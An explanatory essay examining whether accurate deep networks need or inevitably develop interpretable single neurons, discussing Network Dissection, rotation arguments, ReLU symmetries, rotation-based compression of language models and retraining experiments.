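# Whether accurate deep networks need, or must develop, interpretable neurons

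## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the word "bedroom", by passing numbers through a series of simple steps. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the details of those steps by adjusting the network's numerical settings, often millions of them, until its answers on a large set of examples are mostly right. People can therefore measure precisely how well a network works while having little idea how it works. One way to find out is to check whether any of its smallest working parts, called units or neurons, respond to something a person could name. Some of them do, and the question is whether a network must contain such units to classify well.

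In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms, restaurants and streets. They then collected the images that activated each unit in the later layers most strongly and asked paid workers what those images had in common. Although the training labels named only the places and not the objects in them, six units in one layer responded to lamps, each to a particular type. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) opens with unit 13 of the same network, which responds to table lamps.

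### Layers, units and readouts

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the layer below and puts out a new list, and a unit is one entry in that new list. The number that a unit puts out for a given input is its activation. It comes from a weighted sum followed by an activation function:

activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, and the w's and b are settings that training adjusts. ReLU ("rectified linear unit") is a very common activation function. It leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. This kink at zero matters because a stack of layers without such a function would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

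Many image networks are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A unit in a convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map of where the image matches those weights strongly. The whole map counts as one unit. The layer with the six lamp units has 256 units, each with a six-by-six map.

A layer's activations for one input, taken together, form its representation of that input. We can picture the representation as a point in a space with one axis per unit. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) call these axes the native basis in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. The name distinguishes them from other possible axes. A weighted mix of several units is also a direction in the space, and we can measure how far a point lies along it, just as we can measure the activation of a single unit.

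A classifier uses a linear readout to turn a representation into an answer. For each class, the readout multiplies each unit's activation by a weight specific to that class and adds the products to get a score. The class with the highest score is the answer. The readout is normally the network's last step, but researchers can also fit a new one to any layer to learn what information that layer makes available. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images not used in training. It is measured on new images because a network can do well on its training images by memorising them. The scene network of Zhou and colleagues reached 50.0% on its 205 classes, where random guessing would give about 0.5%. Discriminative power is the general term for how well a whole network, or a readout on one of its layers, can tell classes apart on unseen data.

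### What a unit carries and what a layer carries

Neuron-level interpretability is the degree to which single units respond to one concept that people can recognise and name. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) use essentially this definition in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They found that human raters accepted a short description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, and 114 of those 194 units matched objects.

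It is still safer to write that a unit *seems* to detect something. The usual evidence is precision, the proportion of the unit's most strongly activating images that show the concept. One of the lamp units scored 84%. But high precision among those images doesn't show how the unit responds to the rest. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Of the 60 images that activated the unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But the image set contained 1,241 monarchs. The other 1,182 were spread across the unit's lower activations, and 72 of them didn't activate it at all.

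A stricter test also counts the misses. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied unit 150 of another scene classifier, which seems to respond to airplanes. They used a threshold on that unit's activation to separate airplanes from everything else in a different image collection. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on airplanes and on other things so that guessing scores 50%, was 85.6%. That is impressive for a single unit in a network trained without airplane labels, but too low for a reliable detector. Only two of the collection's thousand classes are airplanes, so if the error rate on the other classes is anywhere near the average, most images above the threshold show something else. Interpretability in this sense is a matter of degree, and "detects" is shorthand for a partial ability to tell a concept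 apart from everything else.

A layer can hold the same information whether or not its individual units are interpretable. Suppose a layer has two units, and the classifier needs to know whether a photograph contains a lamp (L) and whether it contains a bed (B), where each value is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In a tidy network, one unit's activation is L and the other's is B, so each unit has an obvious name. In a mixed network, unit 1 has activation L + B and unit 2 has activation L + 2B. Both units respond to lamps and to beds, so neither has a good name, and a person who reads the units one at a time will find them harder to interpret. But twice unit 1 minus unit 2 gives L exactly, and unit 2 minus unit 1 gives B. Both are weighted sums, so a linear readout can make any decision from the mixed units that it could make from the tidy ones.

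Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes features as directions in the layer's activation space, which may or may not line up with the axis of a unit.

Tests of a whole layer can ignore what its individual units respond to. Zhou and colleagues took a second network, trained to classify objects, and fitted a linear readout for the 205 scene classes to its activations. The readout scored 40.8%, which is evidence about what the representation contains.

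Zhou and colleagues removed pieces from bedroom photographs, at each step taking the piece that mattered least to the classification, until the scene network no longer classified them as bedrooms. The smallest image still classified as a bedroom contained the bed in 87% of cases. The network therefore relies on the presence of a bed, and it would be surprising if an accurate one did not, but a single unit doesn't have to carry that information. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had gone further and argued that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. The images that most strongly activated a random mixture looked to them just as meaningful as the images that most strongly activated one unit. They judged this largely by eye, which is weak evidence, but they did identify the assumption behind inspecting units one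 by one, which is that the native basis, with one axis per unit, is better suited to the purpose than any other set of axes.

Neuroscientists have argued about this for much longer. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes a tradition of studying single cells with a clear preferred stimulus. It also describes later work that found such cells relatively uncommon, with much of the information held in populations of cells with ambiguous tuning. The disagreement continues. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that mixtures of neurons in a late stage of visual cortex are easier to interpret than single neurons. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) contains a defence of the single neuron, on the ground that its tuning can sometimes reveal the algorithm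 a whole population carries out.

### Two claims, each in three strengths

The claim that accurate networks need interpretable units is different from the claim that they inevitably develop them. The prerequisite claim is that a network cannot classify well unless some of its units match recognisable concepts. The inevitable-result claim is that a network that classifies well will end up with such units, whether or not they help it classify. Similarly, a petrol engine needs petrol to run and inevitably makes noise. Someone who only inspects running engines will always find both, and has to interfere with an engine to learn which one it needs.

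Each claim also comes in three strengths, depending on which networks it is about.

| Version | Prerequisite | Inevitable result |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: every possible network with a given function | No network can compute an accurate function without interpretable units | Every network that computes an accurate function has interpretable units |
| Training: the networks that training actually finds | Training that prevents such units ends in lower accuracy | Ordinary training for accuracy produces such units every time |
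| Statistical: what tends to go together across networks | Networks with few such units tend to be less accurate | More accurate networks tend to have more such units |

"Function" here means the complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input compute the same function, and so have the same test accuracy, whatever goes on inside them.

In the universal version, the two claims are equivalent, because both rule out an accurate network without interpretable units. One such network refutes both, even if it was built by hand. The statistical version cannot distinguish the claims either, because correlation is symmetric, and a third factor, such as a deeper network or a better training set, might raise both accuracy and interpretability. The claims differ only in the training version. Interpretable units might appear in every ordinary training run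 even though a run that prevented them would reach the same accuracy. The inevitable-result claim would then be true and the prerequisite claim false.

The versions also require different evidence. One counterexample can refute the universal version without affecting the statistical one, just as one tall, thin person refutes "all tall people are heavy" without overturning the correlation between height and weight. The counterexample need not refute the training version either, if training would never produce that network. Bau and colleagues concluded in 2017 that interpretability is neither a prerequisite for discriminative power nor an inevitable result of it, and that it must be measured separately. How many rows of the table this conclusion covers is another question.

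There is some reason to expect a link in trained networks. For each kind of object, Zhou and colleagues counted the scene classes for which it was the most informative object, and compared this with the number of units that responded to it. The correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.54 when they used the object's frequency in the images instead. Object units seem to develop for objects that help identify scenes, as someone who believes the inevitable-result claim would predict. But the finding concerns which objects get units in one network. It does not show that a network without object units would do worse, and 115 of the 256 units in the same layer detected no object.

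### What hangs on the answer

Accuracy is easy to measure, but interpretability is harder because someone has to find out what hundreds or thousands of units respond to. If accuracy guaranteed interpretable units, a good test score would be enough to show that a network had them. If accuracy required interpretable units, examining single units would be a safe way to study any accurate network, because some would always be interpretable. If neither holds, an accurate network may or may not have interpretable units, and researchers would have to examine the units to find out.

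The choice of research tools also depends on whether a network's native axes carry meaning. As de Varda and colleagues point out, if the axes are arbitrary, studying single units reveals nothing that studying random directions would not. It is a mistake to use methods that ignore the axes if they do carry meaning. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) note in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that neuroscientists increasingly use such methods, analysing the geometry of a whole population of neurons while disregarding how each neuron is tuned.

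The question now has practical importance for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, want to trace a model's internal computations to oversee it, including reasoning steps it does not put into words. Most researchers in this area think neurons are a poor basis for this, so they train additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to represent the activations with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This takes extra computation and reproduces the original model imperfectly. Arora and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons account almost entirely for the choice between singular and plural verbs on a standard set of test sentences. That is about as compact as the circuits found with sparse autoencoders. A short list of neurons is easier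 to study, but a neuron can matter to a task without responding to anything a person could name.

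## The mathematical argument from a change of basis

Bau and colleagues concluded that discriminative power neither requires interpretability nor inevitably produces it. They used a few lines of algebra to show how to turn any network into a second one that gives the same answers through different units, and then measured how many of the new units match a concept.

### The construction

Cut a trained network in two at the layer of interest. Let f(x) be the representation that this layer produces for an image x, and let g be all the processing that comes after it, so that the network's answer is g(f(x)). Now take an orthogonal matrix Q. This is a matrix whose transpose Qᵀ (the same numbers with rows and columns swapped) undoes it, so QᵀQf(x) = f(x). Multiplying by Q rotates the whole space of activations around its origin, sometimes with a reflection, and keeps every length and angle. The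 second network needs two changes and a check:

1. Replace the layer's output f(x) with r = Qf(x). For almost any Q, each entry of r is a mixture of all the old units.
2. Replace g with a new function g′ that undoes the rotation and then does what g did: g′(r) = g(Qᵀr).
3. Check the answer: g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

The last line holds for every possible image, so the two networks compute the same function, down to every single mistake.

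Other matrices would also work, including the mixture of lamp and bed units in the previous section, but Bau and colleagues used rotations to avoid numerical problems. In the lamp example, an error of 0.1 in each unit can become an error of 0.3 in the recovered value of L. Undoing a rotation never makes an error vector longer, so the rotated layer does not hold its information in a more fragile form.

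The algebra alone proves nothing about interpretability. If nameable concepts lay along most directions in the space, as Szegedy and colleagues believed, the mixed units would be as easy to name as the old ones. The argument therefore also depends on evidence from real networks. Bau and colleagues found that randomly rotating a 256-unit layer of a scene classifier reduced the number of unique detectors (distinct concepts that at least one unit matches) by 80%.

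Together, the algebra and the measurement refute the claims that all accurate deep networks need interpretable neurons and that they must all develop them. Two networks can compute the same function while one has far fewer interpretable units, so the function does not determine how interpretable the units are. The rotation changed only one layer, and a fifth of the detectors survived, so the result is not an accurate network with no interpretable units. Still, it would be odd to attribute the accuracy to the surviving fifth when losing the other four fifths did not reduce it.

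The training and statistical versions are untouched, because the rotated network is a single case and nobody obtained it by training from scratch.

### Two units, fur and wheel

Suppose a layer has two units. The first responds to fur and the second to wheels, so a cat gives (2, 0) and a car gives (0, 2). Rotate by 45 degrees:

Q = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [−1, 1]]

The first new unit is (fur + wheel)/√2 and the second is (wheel − fur)/√2.

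| Input | Original units (fur, wheel) | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 0) | (√2, −√2) |
| Car | (0, 2) | (√2, √2) |
| Something with both | (2, 2) | (2√2, 0) |
| Something with neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Neither rotated unit can be accurately labelled "fur" or "wheel". The first gives √2 for both the cat and the car, so the images that activate it most strongly would include both cats and cars. The second separates the cat from the car, but it gives zero both for an object with fur and wheels and for an object with neither.

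The rotation loses no information. Multiplying by Qᵀ = (1/√2) [[1, −1], [1, 1]] turns (√2, −√2) back into exactly (2, 0) and (√2, √2) back into exactly (0, 2). A readout can also use the rotated units directly, without undoing the rotation. If the original cat score was fur minus wheel, with weights (1, −1), the weights for the rotated units are Q times those, or (0, −√2). The cat's score is then −√2 × −√2 = 2, as before.

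### Where a ReLU gets in the way

In the construction, the rotation comes after the layer's activation function. Rotating before applying the ReLU would change the function the network computes. For example, an input with activations (4, 0), which is very furry, rotates to (2√2, −2√2), and the ReLU turns this into (2√2, 0). An input with activations (2, 2), which has some fur and some wheel, rotates to (2√2, 0), and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The two inputs now have identical representations, so no later layer can recover the difference between them.

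The argument proves only a limited amount about ordinary networks, because the rotated layer is no longer a ReLU layer. It outputs −√2 for a cat, and a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The next layer can easily adapt to the rotation. If it starts by multiplying its input by a matrix W, replacing W with WQᵀ both undoes the rotation and applies W. But to produce r, the modified network must first compute f(x), with its ReLU, and then rotate the result, so it still computes the fur and wheel values as an intermediate step. A defender of the prerequisite claim could fairly say that Bau and colleagues had hidden the interpretable units but still relied on them.

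In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of basis a layer can absorb without an extra step, for ReLU and several other activation functions. They looked for every invertible matrix A such that applying A before the activation function has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix B after it. The next layer can then cancel B. For ReLU, the only such matrices reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number. Positive scaling works because ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z). A negative factor fails, and so does any mixing of units, for the reason the fur and wheel example illustrates.

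The table below gives their results for three kinds of layer and adds two parts of the transformer, the architecture of large language models. The row on attention heads, which move information between words, follows *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

| Part of a network | Changes of basis that leave the function unchanged |
|---|---|
| Layer with no activation function | Any invertible matrix |
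| Layer with a sigmoid (an S-shaped function from 0 to 1) | Reordering units |
| ReLU layer | Reordering units and rescaling each by a positive number |
| Values inside one attention head | Any invertible matrix, chosen separately for each head |
| Residual stream with RMS normalisation | Any rotation or reflection, the same one throughout the network |

Godfrey and colleagues also proved that if all the symmetries of a ReLU layer preserve a finite set of directions, those directions must lie along the layer's unit axes. They suggested that this might justify interpreting single neurons. The result shows that a ReLU treats these axes differently from other directions, but not that training aligns concepts with them.

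The restriction is severe for some ReLU networks. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) cites a proof by Phuong and Lampert that every architecture includes ReLU networks with no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, though other networks do have more. Any network with the same architecture and function as one of these has the same units, differing only in order and scale. So if the architecture must stay unchanged, the complete function of such a network determines how interpretable its units are. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than computing the same function, because two networks can score equally well and make different mistakes. The result doesn't limit how much the units of two such networks may differ.

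### The residual stream

The construction needs no extra step in a transformer's residual stream, which is a vector (a long list of numbers) that the model keeps for each piece of text. Each block computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Before each block, many current models apply RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by its length, up to a constant.

A rotation does not change lengths, so it makes no difference whether the model rotates first or normalises first. The cat vector (2, 0) has length 2 and normalises to (1, 0). The rotated cat (√2, −√2) also has length 2 and normalises to (1/√2, −1/√2), which is (1, 0) rotated by Q.

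In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) turned this into a theorem they call computational invariance. It requires four edits to the weights: rotating the model's starting vector for each word by Q, merging Qᵀ into the matrix at the entrance of every block, merging Q into the matrix at the exit of every block, and merging Qᵀ into the last matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next word.

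The rotation does not change the model's output. The stream starts as Qx instead of x, and normalising Qx gives the rotated version of normalised x. The entrance matrix cancels the rotation, so the nonlinear part of the block receives the same numbers as in the original model. The exit matrix rotates the block's result z, and adding this to the stream gives Qx + Qz = Q(x + z), so the stream stays rotated by the same Q. The last matrix cancels this rotation.

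*ARO* (2026) stresses that the rotation has to be the same everywhere, because every block adds to the same stream. Normalisation can also break the symmetry. LayerNorm, an older variant, subtracts the average of the coordinates as well as rescaling them. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and a general rotation moves that direction. SliceGPT avoids the problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating.

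The rotated transformer is in one respect a better counterexample than the rotated vision network, because it has the same architecture as the original and the unrotated stream exists nowhere inside it. It is weaker in another respect, because the neurons inside its blocks, which unlike the stream have an activation function, receive exactly the same inputs as before and respond to exactly the same things. The theorem therefore shows that the stream's coordinates need not have any fixed meaning, but it gives no reason to doubt that a neuron has one.

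### Rotation at work in large language models

Engineers rotate language models to reduce the compute needed to run them. SliceGPT deletes part of the residual stream. It passes sample text through the model, finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and rotates the stream so that these become the first axes. The activations vary little along the last axes, so SliceGPT removes those axes and the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The best directions differ between blocks, so it uses a different rotation for each block and inserts a small correcting matrix between them.

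Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, kept 96% of its average score on a set of reasoning tests after SliceGPT removed 25% of it, and 99% after a little retraining. Ashkboos and colleagues also tried deleting the smallest rows and columns without rotating. Removing just a few raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.32 to the thousands.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotation for quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If one coordinate of the stream reaches 80 while the rest are around 1, those values are more than 11 apart, and the rest round to zero. QuaRot multiplies by a randomised Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same size, so each outlier spreads evenly over all coordinates. With 64 coordinates, an outlier of 80 changes each one by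 at most 10. The 4-bit version of LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of the original's accuracy.

QuaRot also rotates activations inside the blocks. In the feed-forward blocks, the rotation comes after the nonlinearity, so no earlier matrix can absorb it and the model has to compute it each time it runs. The next matrix then cancels the rotation. Bau and colleagues use the same construction, including the extra step of computing the rotation.

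Every rotation of the stream gives the same model in full precision, but not after rounding. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied 100 random rotations to LLaMA-2 7B and quantised each version to 4 bits. The best version had an average accuracy 13 points higher than the worst. They therefore trained the rotation, keeping the model's weights frozen, and came within 2.9 points of the full-precision model.

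These methods are now routine. *Activation Denoising* (2026), a study of quantisation, applies QuaRot's rotations by default, and *TopK-Guided* (2026), which speeds up models by skipping small activations, runs all its experiments on rotated weights. So some working language models have residual stream coordinates that are deliberate mixtures of the original ones.

### Objections

One objection is that the rotated network is artificial and training might never produce one like it. This is a good defence of the claim that training must develop interpretable neurons, because the algebra doesn't show which networks training can reach. It doesn't support the claim that every accurate network needs them. The evidence on whether training produces networks like the rotated one is mixed.

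Zhou and colleagues tested whether the upper layers of a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the rest from scratch, once on the original representation and once on a randomly rotated one. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original and 51.7% with the rotated version, so later layers evidently don't need interpretable inputs to learn the task. But the lower layers had already learned their features in the usual basis, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network could have learned them in another. Zhou and colleagues also applied the rotation after the ReLU. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) applied it before the ReLU in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, and retraining did not restore the accuracy.

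In networks without activation functions, the training objective doesn't favour one rotation of the hidden layer over another. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the best solutions of a two-layer linear network. The hidden layer can take nearly any form. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. If the weights must also be as small as possible, which many training methods encourage, the hidden layer is fixed except for rotation or reflection. Mixed units are then exactly as good a solution as interpretable ones. It is doubtful how far this applies to ReLU networks, because a ReLU removes the freedom to rotate the hidden layer.

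Actual searches can also produce very different units. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so an image can show everything a hidden neuron does. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from gradient training, the standard method. The evolved network split the picture into orderly, reusable parts, while the trained one scattered and entangled them. This is a toy case, with one picture and no classification, but both networks came from real searches, not from rotating the units of an existing network.

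A logician might object that the argument proves too much, since every property that depends on coordinates changes under some rotation, and the same reasoning would "refute" all of them. I think we should accept that no such property follows from the function alone. These properties can still be real and important, as in SpinQuant, where the 13-point difference comes entirely from a difference in coordinates.

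Dependence on coordinates can also be a defect for some purposes. In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested programs that read the weights of a small ReLU network and identify the shape it draws. One program's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 24.2% when they reordered and rescaled the units, which leaves the drawing unchanged. It had relied on the arbitrary order and scale of the units. Reordering or positive rescaling does not affect the count of unique detectors, because Bau and colleagues set each unit's threshold at its own top 0.5% of activations. The count therefore stays the same under all the symmetries that ReLU layers share. It does change under rotations, but those are not symmetries of ReLU layers.

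I think the most important objection is that the concepts are still present after the rotation. In the example, fur is still (unit 1 − unit 2)/√2, and in general whatever the old unit i responded to now lies along the direction given by column i of Q, where a linear readout finds it as accurately as before. This is correct, so the argument cannot refute the weaker claim that accurate networks must represent recognisable concepts along *some* directions. A rotation preserves everything a linear readout can find, so it cannot produce a counterexample to that claim.

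Interpretable units make concepts easier to find, but this does not show that accurate networks need or must develop them. Someone who knows the rotation Q can recover the original axes, but someone who has only the rotated network must search infinitely many directions. To find the direction for fur, they would normally collect labelled pictures of fur and fit a readout, which requires thinking of fur first. The researchers who noticed lamp units in the scene network did not have to think of lamps first, because they had a fixed set of units to look through.

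## Experiments that rotate a trained vision network

A network's answers stay the same if a later step undoes a rotation, but only measurement can show whether the rotated units are harder to interpret. Szegedy and colleagues compared individual units with random directions in 2013 and saw no difference in interpretability, but Bau and colleagues measured a large difference in 2017.

### Judging a direction by its top images

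For each unit they studied, Szegedy and colleagues found the held-out images that activated it most. They did the same for random directions, which are mixtures of all the units with random weights. They then looked for a property that the images in each set shared.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" first examined a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The images that most activated one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, and the paper described the unit as sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom. The images that scored highest along one random direction were 2s, and the paper described that direction as sensitive to a loop at the lower left. The researchers repeated the exercise with AlexNet on photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, mostly objects and animals. The top images for both units and random directions again looked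 meaningful to them. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

Someone shown ten similar pictures can usually think of a caption for them. Geometry also makes similar pictures likely. If the representations of two images are a distance d apart, their activations along any unit vector differ by at most d. A network trained to recognise digits tends to place the 2s near one another, so if one 2 has a very high activation along a random direction, its neighbours will too. The images with the highest activations can therefore look similar whichever direction is chosen. Their similarity reflects how the layer groups images, which rotation doesn't change, so it is poor evidence about the axes.

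Szegedy and colleagues themselves noted that top images do not explain how a direction behaves on the rest of the images.

### The Network Dissection test

Bau and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a scoring method called Network Dissection. It requires images in which people have already marked where things are. They merged five existing image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and eleven colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

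The test for a unit k has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all those positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image x and mark the region where it reaches the threshold. Call this region Mₖ(x).
4. For each concept c, compare the marked region with the region L꜀(x) that carries the label, using the formula below.
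5. If the concept with the best score exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The numerator is the area that is both marked and labelled, and the denominator is the area that is marked, labelled or both. Both sums cover every image in the collection that has labels of the relevant kind, so an image in which nobody labelled materials does not affect a unit's score for "wood".

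Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 5,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 3,000 pixels, and 600 pixels are in both. The union is 5,000 + 3,000 − 600 = 7,400 pixels, so the IoU is 600/7,400, or about 0.08. That is twice the cutoff, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though only 12% of its marked area shows lamps and it misses 80% of the lamp area. Still, the cutoff is well above chance. If a unit and a concept each covered 0.5% of the area and overlapped only by chance, the IoU would be about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cutoff. Scores are this low partly because activation maps are much coarser than the labels, so even a good unit marks blurred regions. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cutoff changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank.

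Human raters also judged the labels from Network Dissection. For the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people had found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of these labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of Network Dissection's labels.

The summary figure for a layer is its number of unique detectors, so ten units that detect dogs add only one to the count. A unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden adds nothing, even if a person would easily recognize the concept.

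### Rotating 256 units

If Szegedy and colleagues were right, rotating a layer should change which concepts its units match but leave the number of matches roughly the same. If such matches are instead unusual and arise because training aligns concepts with units, rotation should destroy most of them.

The 80% drop in unique detectors counts against the claim by Szegedy and colleagues. Bau and colleagues measured the drop in conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 scene classes. They drew the rotation Q uniformly from SO(256), the set of all rotations of the layer's 256-dimensional space, by filling a 256-by-256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and then adjusting its columns in turn so that each had length 1 and was perpendicular to the others.

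A random rotation does so much damage because each new unit mixes the old lamp unit's activation with those of many other units. The squared weights in each new unit add up to 1, so with 256 old units a typical weight is 1/16 in size. Suppose the lamp unit has an activation of 16 at some position, and fifty other units have activations of 4 there. The lamp unit contributes about 1 to the new unit. The other fifty contribute about 0.25 each, with random signs, which typically adds up to about 1.8. The new unit's highest activations will therefore depend mostly on things in the picture other than lamps.

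Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer partway. A rotation in many dimensions is a set of ordinary rotations, each in its own plane, and Qᵅ rotates every plane by a fraction α of its full angle. The number of unique detectors fell gradually as α rose, as expected if mixing in other units weakens each unit's match with a concept.

The result of a single random rotation could be due to chance. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues applied ten complete rotations to each of two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on a larger set of scene classes (Places365) and one on ImageNet. The detector count dropped in both networks. It dropped more in the scene network, which they attribute to that network having more detectors to begin with.

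The 80% figure probably overstates the loss somewhat. A ReLU unit never goes below zero, so all its information is at the top of its range. A rotated unit can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, but Network Dissection checks only the positive end. The negative end of a random direction is another random direction, so on average it should match about as many concepts as the positive end. Counting both ends could therefore at most double the share of unique detectors that survive, from 20% to 40%, so the rotation would still remove at least 60% of them.

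### Why the two results differ

The training data cannot explain the disagreement, because Szegedy and colleagues used an AlexNet on ImageNet and Zhou and colleagues found a drop in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The results more likely differ because the two groups measured different things.

Zhou and colleagues compared the best original unit with the best rotated unit for each of five concepts. For most of the concepts, the original unit had both more consistent top images and a higher IoU. The exception was heads, where the rotated unit's top images looked highly consistent but its IoU over the whole collection was lower. Someone who saw only those top images would have had no reason to prefer the original unit.

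A direction that ranks ten pictures of heads highest and orders everything else almost at random would have a perfect top row but an IoU close to zero. Szegedy and colleagues showed about ten images per direction from the MNIST test set of 10,000, so they judged each direction by about the top 0.1% of images. IoU takes in far more, because every labelled pixel the unit misses and every unlabelled pixel it marks lowers the score.

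Top images can mislead about original units too. The AlexNet unit with 59 monarch butterflies among its top 60 images activated much less on most of the other monarchs. Top images make almost any direction seem more selective than it is, which hides the difference between a fairly good direction and a bad one.

The later result does not refute everything that Szegedy and colleagues believed. They described their units only as "high level", and Network Dissection works on convolutional units, which have a map to compare with the labels. AlexNet's last few layers are fully connected (every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below) and have no maps. Rotating conv5 does not rule out that the units in those layers are as arbitrary as Szegedy and colleagues thought.

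### Retraining after a rotation

An exact inverse of the rotation always exists, but a network trained on rotated activations might not learn it or anything as good. In a retraining check, Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations at pool5, the step after conv5 that keeps only the strongest activation in each small neighbourhood, and retrained only the three fully connected layers above it. Accuracy rose from 50.3% by about 1.5 percentage points with both the rotated and the unrotated activations, so the rotation made almost no difference.

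The first retrained layer should learn about equally well from the rotated and original versions of its input. It begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, and its random starting weights normally favour no direction over any other. Plain gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error, doesn't favour any direction either. The check was therefore not a strong test of whether the axes matter.

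Brown and colleagues ran a more severe experiment. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They then multiplied the first layer's values by a random rotation *before* the ReLU, froze that layer, and retrained all the layers after it. They did the same with the second layer, and so on up the network.

Even after retraining, the error was substantially higher, and it rose more as they rotated further up the network. The rotated layers did about as badly as the same layers frozen with random, untrained weights. The error also rose significantly when they rotated and froze only one layer at a time, so the damage does not come only from combining rotations. Rotating the first few layers did less harm than rotating later ones, which fits earlier evidence that a vision network's early layers don't need much training.

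These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues because one group applied the rotation before the ReLU and the other applied it after. Here, z denotes a layer's values before the ReLU.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the next layer receives | Q·ReLU(z) | ReLU(Q·z) |
| Can a matrix recover ReLU(z)? | Yes, Qᵀ | No, in general |
| Layers retrained | Three fully connected layers | All later layers |
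| Accuracy after retraining | 51.7%, against 51.9% without rotation | Far below the original 92%, and similar to untrained layers |

As in the fur and wheel example, rotating before a ReLU can give two different inputs identical activations. If those inputs belong to different classes, retraining later layers cannot separate them.

Training sets each unit's weights so that the ReLU cuts off values the network doesn't need. After a random rotation, the ReLU receives random mixtures of the units' values and cuts them off at points that training did not set. An untrained layer does much the same to its own input, which may be why the rotated and untrained layers performed about equally badly.

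Brown and colleagues found a rotation that lowers accuracy, but they did not measure interpretability, so their result does not show that accurate networks need interpretable units. Their experiment shows that a trained layer depends on which mixtures of its inputs go into each ReLU, but those mixtures may not match any concept that people have a word for. They also kept the rotated layers frozen. If those layers could be trained further, the network might recover its accuracy by undoing the rotation or by learning other axes that work just as well.

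### Do separately trained networks share axes?

Researchers can test whether training prefers a particular set of axes by comparing two networks trained from different random starting weights, without deciding what any unit means. The networks should have the same units in a different order if training strongly prefers one set, and unrelated units if many sets work equally well.

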